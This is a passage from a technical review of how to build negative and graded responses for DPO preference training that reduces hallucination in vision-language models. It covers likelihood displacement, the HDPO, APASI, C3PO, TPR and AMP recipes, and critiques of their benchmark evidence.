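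They produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most.

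An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next word by multiplying a vector for the word with a vector for the text so far. Suppose each vector is a single number, and the word's number measures how affirmative it is, with +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". To prefer "No" over "Never", DPO moves the text's number in the direction of their difference, $-2-(-3) = +1$. If it moves by one unit, the logit of "No" changes by −2, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +2. This lowers the loss because "No" rises relative to "Never", but "Yes" rises relative to both.

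The example leaves out the changes to the words' own vectors, which do push "No" up. Razin and colleagues analyse both effects together and find that the positive response tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two responses more similarly.

For longer responses, they measure similarity with the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). If $h^+$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positive response, and $h^-$ the same sum over the negative response, then

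$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2.$$

They sorted two general chat datasets by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. Subsets with higher scores produced more displacement. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

That matters for methods such as RLHF-V, whose pairs may differ in a single word. According to the theory, such pairs should be risky if the model represents both responses in nearly the same way. The edit-distance result means that a small textual difference alone isn't enough to identify a bad pair. But few pairs in general chat data are likely to differ by only one word, so the result may not apply to corrected captions.

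When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so much of the training made one refusal less likely in favour of another. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. An image-captioning dataset has the same problem if the two captions in a pair have nearly the same content.

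Ren and Sutherland describe another way to lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. In the toy model, a step of size 1 against the cat caption, without the push toward the preferred response, changes the cat caption's logit by −0.7 and raises the other logits by their own probabilities. The probabilities become 0.54 for the faithful caption, 0.14 for the cat, 0.22 for the red sofa and 0.10 for the five books. The caption that was already most likely gains the most. If the model had started with 0.4 on the red sofa and 0.2 on the faithful caption, the red sofa would have risen to 0.54.

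In the toy model, the push for the positive caption cancels this effect. In a real model, the push only partly cancels it, because the two responses create different contexts once their words diverge. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, nearly every response they tracked lost probability during DPO, including the positive ones. The exception was the text made of the model's most likely next words, whose average log probability rose from −113 to −63. The effect is strongest when the negative response was already unlikely, which is another reason to be careful with errors the model would never make.

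The evidence from multimodal models is less direct. Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 with plain DPO on about 320,000 pairs, and its POPE score fell from 88.48 to 86.89 for the 14B model and from 88.80 to 86.85 for the 8B model. They attribute the drop to likelihood displacement, because the implicit reward of the positive responses declined after an early rise. But that reward still ended at about +2, which is a log ratio of +20 with their $\beta$ of 0.1. The positive responses were still far more likely than under the reference model, so overall there was no displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

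The push against negatives may still have caused the damage. Huang and colleagues' own loss reduces that push once the gap between the two responses is large enough, and the 14B model trained with this loss scored 89.22 on POPE. Their dataset is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the push against negatives, but only for those to which the model already assigns low probability. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 84.9 on MMBench, a general test, with plain DPO and 89.6 with the paper's method. But the method also changes the fine-tuning before DPO, and MMBench doesn't measure hallucination specifically.

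### One recipe over a whole dataset

If a recipe produces only certain errors, a model trained on them should improve on some tests and not on others. Fu and colleagues compared several earlier methods on LLaVA-v1.5-7B in their HDPO paper. They included methods from the previous section and three others: VLFeedback, which uses AI feedback; CLIP-DPO, which uses CLIP-type models to judge responses; and CSR (calibrated self-rewarding), in which the model scores its own responses.

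| Method | POPE F1 (higher is better) | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ (lower is better) | AMBER Cover (higher is better) | AMBER Hal (lower is better) | AMBER F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.1 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 35.1 | 74.5 |
| VLFeedback | 83.7 | 40.3 | – | – | – |
| POVID | 86.9 | 35.2 | – | – | – |
| CLIP-DPO | 85.8 | – | 47.8 | 16.6 | 82.9 |
| HA-DPO | 86.9 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 29.9 | 78.2 |
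| SeVa | 86.8 | 54.6 | 53.4 | 35.6 | 84.1 |
| BPO | 83.1 | 42.2 | 58.8 | 33.5 | 84.5 |
| CSR | 87.0 | 19.6 | 45.0 | 16.9 | 76.0 |

(Fu and colleagues copied the figures for VLFeedback, POVID and CLIP-DPO from other papers, so small differences from the other rows may not mean much.)

SeVa raised AMBER F1, the score on yes/no questions, from 74.5 to 84.1, but it made captions slightly worse, with $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rising from 51.2 to 54.6. CSR greatly reduced hallucinated objects in captions but improved only slightly on the questions. The contrast is sharper on the 13B model, where SeVa raised F1 from 73.0 to 84.8 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 48.0 to 59.8, while CSR halved $\text{CHAIR}_s$ to 24.0 and barely changed F1, at 73.1.

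Fu and colleagues attribute SeVa's results to its training data, which consists mainly of questions and short answers. This limits the format of the data, but not necessarily the types of error in it. SeVa's questions are mostly about text in images and AMBER's are not, so the gain in F1 suggests that corrections can carry over from one type of error to another, at least when the format stays the same.

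BPO's results need a different explanation, because its POPE F1 fell from 86.1 to 83.1 while its AMBER F1 rose by ten points, even though both scores come from yes/no questions. The positive class is "yes" for POPE's F1 and "no" for AMBER's, so a model that answers "no" more often could gain on AMBER and lose on POPE. The F1 scores alone can't confirm that this happened. If it did, part of SeVa's gain on AMBER might also come from answering "no" more often.

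The amount a model writes affects the scores too. BPO's captions covered more of the objects in each image, and CSR's covered fewer. When Fu and colleagues asked for descriptions of 800 words, BPO reduced the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated from 9.0% to 6.4%. But the share of responses with at least one hallucination rose from 45.1% to 55.3%, because the model named many more objects.

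The clearest support for the claim about narrow recipes comes from prompts that contain false statements about the image. HA-DPO, SeVa and BPO were not designed to train on such prompts. Before preference training, 85.1% of responses contained a hallucinated object. The share was 86.1% after HA-DPO, 86.1% after SeVa and 81.2% after BPO. HDPO, which does train on such prompts, reduced it to 52.0%. BPO's training did partly carry over to these prompts, cutting the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated from 39.1% to 22.3%, but most responses still contained at least one hallucinated object.

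These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the negatives, because the methods also differ in their data and positives. BPO, for example, used many times more examples than SeVa and took its positives from a different source. The overall scores also combine error types, so they can't show whether a method whose negatives rarely contain wrong counts leaves counting errors uncorrected.

A single recipe can improve results on several benchmarks. HA-DPO, which corrects the model's own descriptions, improved POPE, CHAIR and AMBER F1, but its gains were moderate, and the 13B model's $\text{CHAIR}_s$ fell only from 48.0 to 46.0.

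### One negative per input, or several

Suppose a builder adds the red sofa and the five books as negatives alongside the cat. The toy model lets us compare the results at equal effort. In each row below, the faithful caption's logit rises by the total amount that the negatives' logits fall.

| | Faithful | Cat | Red sofa | Five books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful +1, cat −1 | 0.726 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.067 |
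| Faithful +1, each error −⅓ | 0.717 | 0.142 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Faithful +3, cat −3 | 0.962 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| Faithful +3, each error −1 | 0.973 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

With the smaller update, one negative aimed at the most common error does slightly better overall than three. With the larger update, three negatives do better, with a total error rate of 2.7% compared with 3.8% for the single negative. By then, the single negative has almost eliminated the most common error, the cat, so reducing it further achieves little. Several negatives therefore help mainly once the most common error is rare.

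A builder can get some of the same benefit by changing the negative between rounds, as RLAIF-V does. After the first update, new samples from the model will contain the red sofa, now the most common error, more often than the cat.

A training set with one negative per input can still cover many error types, because the error can vary from input to input. Suppose a builder has 4,000 photographs and writes one negative for each, with 1,000 negatives containing a wrong object, 1,000 a wrong attribute, 1,000 a wrong count and 1,000 a wrong relation. Each error type gets as many comparisons as it would from 1,000 photographs with four negatives each, and the model trains on four times as many images. This only works if a correction learned on one photograph carries over to others, but all preference training depends on that, since users will ask about photographs that weren't in the training set.

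So the argument from the single pair shows that a dataset needs varied negatives, either within each input or across inputs, but it doesn't establish that every input needs several.

Li, Wang and colleagues offer some evidence on how the number and variety of negatives affect training, although their negatives are images, not responses. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same data in several ways and averaged the percentage improvement across nine scores. Plain DPO on text pairs improved the scores by an average of 21.13%. Adding three randomly chosen negative images per example raised the average improvement to 22.23%, and adding three images chosen to be difficult and different from each other raised it to 30.09%.

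More negatives therefore made little difference until the researchers selected them carefully. The average improvement of 30.09% exaggerates the gain, because a score that starts low can double easily. One HallusionBench score, which rose from 12.30 to 24.83, accounts for over a third of that improvement. On the 96 questions in MMHal-Bench, the model hallucinated in 49 answers before training, 36 with plain DPO, 35 with random images and 31 with selected ones. POPE accuracy fell slightly in all three cases.

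The comparison also lacks a version with a single selected image, so the gain could come from better negatives rather than from having three of them. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that holds the total number of negatives constant.

Cost may be a better reason to use several negatives per input. A reliable positive response can require a human annotator or a strong model with access to the image, whereas changing "blue" to "red" in that response is enough to make a negative. A builder with 1,000 checked captions and no budget for more can still get 4,000 comparisons by writing four negatives for each. But all 4,000 comparisons use the same 1,000 captions as positives, so a mistake in one caption is rewarded four times.

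## Building negatives for each cause of error

A builder can plan varied negatives from a list of error types or a list of causes. In the first approach, a person or a stronger model edits a good caption to make an object, colour, count or position wrong. In the second, the builder recreates the conditions under which the model tends to go wrong and collects the resulting mistakes.

Fu and colleagues take the second approach in HDPO. They name three causes of error: weak vision, long responses, and conflict between the text and the image. For each cause, they set up the condition, let the model respond, and use its response as the negative.

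### The HDPO recipes

For weak vision, the aim is to make the model describe an image without the parts it relies on most. In each layer of a language model, every token draws on the earlier tokens with different weights, called attention. HDPO scores each image token $v$ by its average weight at layer 2, over the $h$ attention heads:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h} A^{(j)}_{\text{last},\,v}.$$

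Here $A^{(j)}_{\text{last},\,v}$ is the weight that head $j$ puts on $v$ when the model processes the latest token. The model then keeps only the 500 image tokens with the lowest scores. LLaVA-v1.5 turns an image into 576 tokens, so this removes the 76 with the most attention, about 13%. For the dog photograph, the removed tokens might cover the dog's head, and the model might write "cat" while still getting the sofa right.

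The positive responses for this part are 6,000 detailed GPT-4V captions from the ShareGPT4V collection and 4,000 corrected descriptions from HA-DPO. The ShareGPT4V captions were much longer than the negatives, so Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini shorten them. Otherwise, the model could have learned during DPO to distinguish positives from negatives by length.

For long responses, they start from 6,000 ShareGPT4V captions of more than 300 tokens:

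1. Cut the last two sentences from the caption.
2. Add a hint phrase, such as "Moreover" or "There is something else that needs to be mentioned", and let LLaVA-v1.5-7B continue.
3. Add the new text to the caption and repeat, until there are three continuations.

Without the hint phrase, the model tended to end its response quickly and include little content. Using three continuations also keeps the negatives about as long as the positives on average.

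The two responses in such a pair open with identical text, which cancels in the DPO loss. All of the training signal therefore comes from the endings, where LLaVA's errors are most common. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) instead corrects the response earlier, on the grounds that one hallucination leads to more. If the model has already hallucinated a cat on the sofa, a later sentence about the cat's food bowl is partly a consequence of that first mistake, which a negative that differs only at the end doesn't address.

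For conflict, GPT-4o-mini rewrites a good caption, changing details such as the number, kind, position and colour of objects. The false description goes before an ordinary question. For the dog photograph, the prompt might be "A cat lies on a red sofa. Describe the image." If LLaVA's answer includes the cat, that answer becomes the negative response and the original caption is the positive one. This part has another 6,000 examples.

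The false description stays in the prompt during training so that the model learns to answer correctly despite it. Without it, the pair would only teach the model to avoid those errors when asked an ordinary question. However, a model trained only on prompts with false descriptions might learn to discount whatever the user says about an image. Adding some prompts with true descriptions would be an easy precaution.

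HDPO doesn't check that the negatives are wrong, which Fu and colleagues list as a limitation. LLaVA may add a true sentence after "Moreover", or describe the dog correctly even with 76 tokens missing. Training on the pair then makes the model less likely to produce a correct statement.

Each of the 22,000 examples is an ordinary preference pair with one negative response, so the negatives vary only from one example to another. The loss is plain DPO. Training took three hours on eight A800 GPUs for LLaVA-v1.5-7B and four hours for the 13B model.

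### Does each kind of negative fix its own kind of error?

The full method reduced hallucination in captions by a wide margin and left POPE almost unchanged:

| | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{CHAIR}_s$ (lower is better) | 51.2 | 16.6 | 48.0 | 15.4 |
| POPE F1 (higher is better) | 86.1 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| AMBER Hal (lower is better) | 35.1 | 15.8 | 31.0 | 16.5 |
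| AMBER Cover (higher is better) | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| AMBER F1 (higher is better) | 74.5 | 84.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Cover fell by less than two points, so the model didn't achieve this mainly by mentioning fewer objects. The training data contains only descriptions, yet the score on AMBER's yes/no questions also rose by eight to ten points.

Fu and colleagues also trained the 7B model on parts of the data, removing one kind of negative after another. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 6,000 weak-vision examples alone.

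| Negatives in the training data | Examples | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.2 | 14.2 | 74.5 |
| Conflict | 6,000 | 51.2 | 15.1 | 78.1 |
| Weak vision | 6,000 | 48.2 | 13.7 | 80.2 |
| Long responses, conflict | 12,000 | 28.4 | 7.5 | 78.9 |
| All three | 22,000 | 16.6 | 5.1 | 84.1 |

The results for the long-response negatives fit the idea of targeted training best. Adding them to the conflict negatives cut $\text{CHAIR}_s$, which is measured on long captions, from 51.2 to 28.4, while the score on yes/no questions barely changed. The conflict negatives alone improved the yes/no score by 3.6 points but did not improve ordinary captions, which contain no conflict.

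The effect of the weak-vision negatives is harder to interpret. Alone they lowered $\text{CHAIR}_s$ by only three points, but adding them to the other two kinds lowered it by almost twelve. The kinds may reinforce each other, or some of the gain may come from the 10,000 examples this step added, since Fu and colleagues found that larger datasets with the same proportions gave better results. In the table, only the two sets of 6,000 compare kinds of negative with the same amount of data.

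They also didn't run the obvious test of training one model on each kind of negative and trying all of them under each condition. They ran the harder tests only on the full model. When the prompt asked for 800 words, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 45.1% to 21.4%, and Cover stayed at about 54. When false statements preceded the request, Cover rose from 36.3 to 49.5, so the model was describing more of what was in the image. Those false statements came from the same recipe and GPT-4o-mini prompt as the ones in training. A user's misunderstanding or an outdated caption on a web page might look quite different.

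Fu and colleagues also compared two ways of weakening the model's vision. Training on 6,000 negatives made with heavy image noise raised $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 51.2 to 62.8, while training on negatives made with missing image tokens lowered it to 48.2. They tried only one noise level, so the result may not hold for noise in general, but it does suggest that what the negatives contain matters more than the fact that the model's vision was weakened.

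### Several causes in one negative

HDPO puts each cause of error in a separate example, but a single negative can combine several. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called APASI. Its negatives combine three tendencies of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which mentions absent objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, relies on language more than on the image, and makes more mistakes late in a response. Deleting the first sentence of the model's descriptions lowered $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 51.0 to 49.8, while deleting the fifth lowered it to 37.0.

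The procedure needs no outside model and no annotations:

1. The model describes each image, and the description becomes the positive response. A program counts which objects appear together across all the descriptions.
2. The program picks a sentence to replace. Later sentences have a higher chance, and the first one is exempt.
3. It chooses an object that often appears with the others but isn't in this description, and puts it into an opening such as "There is a coffee table".
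4. The model completes the sentence without seeing the image, and the result replaces the original sentence.

The third step is the weak point because an object that the description leaves out may still be in the photograph. If the photograph shows a coffee table that the model didn't mention, the negative is more accurate than intended.

Because the procedure has separate parts, Lu and colleagues could change one at a time with about 23,000 training examples.

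| Version | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0 |
| Full method | 38.1 |
| Sentence position chosen without weighting | 39.7 |
| Random absent objects | 44.4 |
| No prescribed object | 66.7 |

This is better evidence about causes than HDPO's, since the amount of data stays roughly the same. Choosing objects that usually appear together accounts for about six of the thirteen points gained, while the position of the error accounts for less than two. The last row shows the risk of collecting negatives without checking them. When no object was prescribed, the model often wrote a true sentence, and training on those pairs made it hallucinate more than before.

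The improvement was also limited to what the negatives covered. On two general benchmarks, the trained model improved in every category except mathematics and reading text in images. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the data, which covers objects but not characters or symbols. The method did work on a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B, reducing $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 44.4 to 23.8.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) narrows the target further by building its pairs from the model's own samples and the class names that an object detector returns for the image. This takes few resources, but class names can't be used to check attributes, such as whether a response gives the right colour for the sofa.

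### Inducing errors in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the chain can also contain hallucinations. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were both built on, which has no explicit reasoning. The reasoning models hallucinated more on AMBER and paid less attention to the image.

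Most answers contained a hallucination when the reasoning chain did, but almost none did when the chain was free of them. Fang and colleagues infer that errors in the chain cause errors in the answer. That is plausible, but a confusing photograph could also cause both.

Their method, C3PO, first fine-tunes the model on its own chains, after a program has removed the 10% of tokens that carry the least information. The fine-tuned model then writes three negatives for each of 20,000 image-question pairs from the RLAIF-V dataset:

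- its ordinary chain and answer
- a chain and answer written with 30% of the visual input masked at random
- a chain and answer written under an instruction to add plausible details that the image doesn't support

For the positive, Qwen3-VL-30B corrects the ordinary chain with as few changes as possible, and the dataset's reference answer follows it.

So this method does use several negatives per input. The loss is still built from pairs, however. With $z_w$ for the corrected chain and $z_1, z_2, z_3$ for the negative ones, the part that deals with reasoning is

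$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chain}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,z_w) - \hat r(x,z_k)\big),$$

which is the DPO loss three times over with the same positive. A similar sum covers the chain and answer together, and an extra term keeps the implicit reward of the positive from falling.

The input $x$ in this formula is the original image and question. The mask and the misleading instruction are used only to produce the errors and do not appear during training. C3PO therefore gives the model no practice at resisting a misleading prompt, whereas HDPO keeps its false statements in the prompt. The model wrote C3PO's negatives itself, but because it was induced to make errors, some may be responses it would rarely give to the ordinary question. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises that objection against predefined and randomly edited negatives, and builds its own during training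 from the model's current failures.

Fang and colleagues tested five 7B reasoning models, with 300 images for the captions:

| Model | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ before | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ after | AMBER F1 before | AMBER F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 35.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 35.3 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 40.0 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| MM-R1 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 88.2 | 89.3 |
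| ThinkLite | 41.7 | 38.0 | 87.0 | 88.3 |

The improvements are consistent but much smaller than HDPO's. The difference in $\text{CHAIR}_s$ amounts to five captions for R1-Onevision and 16 for Orsta-R1. Older methods did no better on these models. RLAIF-V's training even raised R1-Onevision's score to 39.0, so large gains on LLaVA-v1.5 are a poor predictor of gains on a reasoning model.

The two induced negatives contributed part of the gain. When Fang and colleagues left both out for Orsta-R1, $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rose from 35.3 to 37.0, and the share of sentences that GPT-4o-mini judged to contradict detailed annotations rose from 26.3% to 28.4%. The original model's share was 30.6%. But leaving them out also cut the comparisons per input from three to one. Fang and colleagues report no version with only the mask or only the instruction, so it's unclear whether both are needed.

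*Reasoning Matters* (2026) isolates the reasoning chain by keeping the preferred answer fixed and comparing its probability after a good chain and after a damaged one. It damages the chain by deleting tokens, using attention to choose which ones. Because the answer stays the same, the comparison tests whether the reasoning supports it, without interference from differences in answer wording.

### One error per negative, or several at once

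Whatever the cause, a builder has to decide how many mistakes to put into each negative. Here are two options for the dog photograph:

- *Isolated:* "A brown dog lies on a red sofa with three books to its left."
- *Compound:* "A brown cat lies on a red sofa with five books to its right."

The compound caption covers four error types in a single comparison. It is also easier to judge, since nobody would prefer it to the faithful caption.

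Its weakness is that all four errors share DPO's single weight for the pair. Suppose the model has learned that the animal isn't a cat, and this alone has raised the implicit reward gap between the two responses to 2. The weight is then $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$, down from 0.5. The red sofa error therefore gets about a quarter of the weight it would get in a new pair of its own, even if the model has learned nothing about the sofa.

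The compound caption also lowers the probability of "red" in the wrong context, after "A brown cat lies on a". In use, a model that recognises the dog will choose the colour after "A brown dog lies on a". Some of the correction will probably carry over to that context, but the isolated caption applies it there directly.

Training on isolated negatives may lower the probability of the positive as well, because the model represents the two responses so similarly, as the work of Razin and colleagues on likelihood displacement suggests. A small edit can also produce an absurd caption, which the model can recognize as wrong without the image. When Lu and colleagues swapped single object words instead of replacing a sentence, one caption described a man "holding a car with long streamers", where the original had a kite. Training on these captions left $\text{CHAIR}_s$ at 49.6, hardly better than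 the 51.0 without training.

*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) has a useful remedy, although it is a benchmark and not a training set. Gemini-3-Flash inserts errors into captions, in ten categories that include number, colour, material, spatial relation and misread text. GPT-5.2 then tries to find them from the caption alone. An error that can be found without the image is a poor test of vision, and for the same reason a poor negative. Changing a blue sofa to a red one would easily pass this check, because both colours are plausible to a reader who can't see the image.

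The most direct evidence on the number of errors comes from APASI, where Lu and colleagues varied the share of sentences they replaced in descriptions that averaged 5.5 sentences.

| Share replaced | Sentences in an average description | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none or one | 49.2 |
| 0.2 | one | 38.1 |
| 0.3 | about two | 38.1 |
| 0.4 | about two | 42.4 |
| 0.5 | about three | 41.3 |
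| 0.6 | about three | 46.4 |

(At 0.1, about half the descriptions were too short for any replacement, which left their pairs unusable.)

One or two false sentences worked better than three. But all the false sentences were about invented objects, so the table doesn't show what happens when a negative combines a wrong object, a wrong colour and a wrong count.

*Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called TPR. It samples ten responses, splits them into single claims, and groups the claims by topic, such as the colour of the sofa or the number of books. The model then answers a question about each topic to produce more versions of the claim, and a larger model scores all the versions against the image. The positive response combines the best version for each topic. In the basic variant, the negative combines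 the worst versions, so it contains as many errors as the available claims allow.

On Object HalBench, this approach reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B responses with a hallucinated object from 53.6% to 4.0%, so compound negatives did not prevent training from reducing object errors.

A second variant starts the same way but uses less obvious errors for the last 40% of the data. In one published example, the basic negative adds two people, paper plates and a bowl to a table with pizzas, while the subtler one adds only the bowl. The overall score improved slightly, to 3.4%. Compared with the basic variant, accuracy rose by 35.7 points on spatial relations and 20.8 on quantities, but only 8.3 on attributes and 5.3 on the existence of objects.

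This is expected if obvious object errors mask the other errors. But the test is small. The percentages are consistent with 14 questions about spatial relations and 24 about quantities, which would mean that each of the two large gains comes from five more correct answers. The second variant's errors are also both fewer and subtler, so the result doesn't show that isolating them caused the gains.

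Both groups ended up training in the same order, from negatives with many or obvious errors to negatives with few or subtle ones. In APASI, reducing the share of false sentences from 0.6 to 0.2 over three rounds lowered $\text{CHAIR}_s$ to 31.7, compared with 38.1 after a single round at 0.2. On MM-Vet, the reverse order and a constant share both gave less steady progress. A builder with a fresh model can reasonably start with compound negatives and switch to isolated ones once the common errors have become rare.

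TPR's topics would also make it easy to build isolated negatives of a chosen type. For example, a builder could take the best version of everything except the number of books, and have the model work the wrong number into the text. He and colleagues found this rewriting step essential. In a comparison with 8,000 examples, splicing the claims in without it raised the rate of responses with a hallucinated object from 5.9% to 35.5%.

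*Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025) also stores a bounding box with each pair to mark the part of the image the error concerns. Even without boxes, isolated negatives are easier to track because each can have a label such as "count" or "relation", and the builder can tally the labels to see which error types the dataset lacks.

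## Building graded responses, including "I don't know"

A builder who has written both isolated and compound negatives for the same photograph can also rank them against each other:

| Rank | Caption | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A brown dog lies on a blue sofa with three books to its left | none |
| 2 | A brown dog lies on a red sofa with three books to its left | colour |
| 3 | A brown dog lies on a red sofa with five books to its left | colour, count |
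| 4 | A brown cat lies on a red sofa with five books to its left | colour, count, object |

Captions 2 and 3 are suboptimal responses, which rank between the positive response and the negative one. They allow comparisons that a single pair can't. For example, caption 3 gets the sofa and the books wrong but should still rank above caption 4.

A builder can also get suboptimal responses by collecting answers from weaker and stronger models, or by writing "I don't know" where the model might otherwise make something up.

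### Answers from models of different strength

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs*, collect answers from several models in their AMP framework. They give two reasons for using more than one pair. First, if the positive and negative responses are far apart, the model can separate them by obvious errors and learn little about subtle ones. Second, if training compares each response only with the next one down, the worst response appears in a single comparison, so its errors have little effect on training.

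AMP relies on the expectation that larger models, and models with more training data, make fewer mistakes. It has two recipes:

- *Model size.* LLaVA models with about 2, 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters answer the same question. The dataset's own answer, the reference answer, goes on top, which makes five responses.
- *Training data.* Zhang and colleagues fine-tune LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 image-text pairs. The original model and the three fine-tuned ones each answer the question, and the reference answer again goes on top.

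Both recipes use models from one family to keep the answers similar in style. They differ in how close the negatives are to the model being trained, LLaVA-v1.5. In the first recipe, the answer expected to be worst comes from the 2B model and may contain mistakes that a 7B model would rarely make. In the second, it comes from the 7B model itself.

Zhang and colleagues describe the data as free of human annotators, but only the ranking was done without them. Of the 11,000 training examples, 4,000 come from earlier human-annotated data. Another 2,000 are dialogues for which annotators picked the best of five answers, discarding the dialogue if even that answer contained a hallucination.

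### Putting the answers in order

Asking people to rank the answers takes a lot of work, because $K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or ten pairs for five responses. The judgements can also contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues had people and GPT-4V compare answers from three models, one pair at a time. The results formed a cycle (A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A) in about 14% of cases for people and 11% for GPT-4V. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so many of these comparisons were probably close to guesses.

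A cycle of three preferences teaches the model nothing useful. The three differences in implicit reward always sum to zero, so training can't make all of them positive. The total DPO loss is lowest when the three implicit rewards are equal, as they are before training.

AMP avoids cycles by giving each answer a score. The procedure, called auto-check, uses the reference answer and never looks at the image:

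1. A program finds the nouns in each answer and extends each one to the longest phrase around it, such as "a white motorhome, which is parked on a street". It skips abstract nouns and words such as "photo".
2. CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into a vector.
3. For each phrase in the reference answer, the program looks for the most similar phrase in the model's answer. A similarity above 0.85 counts as a match.
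4. The program does the same for the sentences that contain the phrases, and averages the two results.

With $s_m$ for the vectors of the $M$ reference phrases and $g_n$ for those of the model's answer, the score for phrases is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_n \cos(s_m, g_n) > 0.85\Big].$$

The answer with the highest accuracy ranks first, and the similarities themselves break ties.

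This formula measures how much of the reference answer the model reproduces, but doesn't penalize anything the model adds. If an answer repeats the faithful caption of the dog photograph word for word and then adds "A cat sleeps on the floor", it still gets a perfect score because every reference phrase and sentence has an exact match. The shorter answer "A brown dog lies on a blue sofa" contains no hallucination but scores lower because it leaves out the books. Small errors may also pass, since the similarity between "a red sofa" and "a blue sofa" could well be above 0.85.

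Even so, auto-check made a large difference. The table shows the share of MMHal-Bench answers that contained a hallucination after training LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Before training, the share was 0.61.

| Order of the answers | Model-size recipe | Training-data recipe |
|---|---|---|
| As expected from size or data | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Ranked by GPT-4V | 0.44 | – |
| Corrected by auto-check | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Model size alone is therefore a poor guide to which answer is better. Training on four responses per input in the uncorrected order did no better than the rate of 0.47 from training on ordinary pairs of the reference answer and the 34B model's answer.

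In the published version, Zhang and colleagues add a manual check of 2,000 samples and estimate that 2.25% of AMP's rankings are inconsistent, compared with 14.40% for people and 11.95% for GPT-4V. But a ranking built from scores can't contain a cycle, so the 2.25% must measure something other than cycles, perhaps how often a person disagreed with the order. If so, the three figures aren't comparable.

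Results on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, suggest that auto-check's preference for fuller answers may have had a drawback. With the model-size recipe, the 7B model's overall F1 rose from 85.9 to 86.9, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 42.2% to 48.0%. But its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 83.1% on the adversarial subset, where the absent objects are the most plausible. The model seems to have become more likely to answer "yes" in general, including about plausible objects that aren't there.

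### More levels or more comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model with two to five levels:

| Levels | Answers used | Comparisons per input | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | reference, 34B | 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | reference, 34B, 13B | 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | reference, 13B, 7B, 2B | 6 | 0.35 |
| 5 | reference, 34B, 13B, 7B, 2B | 10 | 0.41 |

Four levels also gave the best results on the paper's two other tests, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fifth level added too much noise.

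The rows differ in more than the number of levels. Multi-level DPO, the loss used in AMP, compares every pair of responses, so four levels give six comparisons per input, while two levels give one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more training signal. The rows also differ in which models produced the responses. Only the four-level set leaves out the 34B model, so the drop at five levels could mean that this model's answers were hard to rank correctly.

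The results also depend on selection, because Zhang and colleagues tried different sets of models and report only the best one for each number of levels. The reference answer is in every reported set. If it was always included, there were four possible sets for two levels, six for three and four for four, but only one for five. The five-level result therefore had no chance to benefit from a lucky choice. (On a test of 96 questions, the difference between 0.41 and 0.35 is about six answers.)

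A second experiment helps separate the effect of levels from the effect of comparisons. It uses only the four-level data, where S is the reference answer and A, B and C are the other three, ranked from best to worst.

| Comparisons in training | Number | Hallucination rate | Average score (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S over B | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| S over A | 1 | 0.51 | 2.61 |
| S over A, A over B | 2 | 0.43 | 2.68 |
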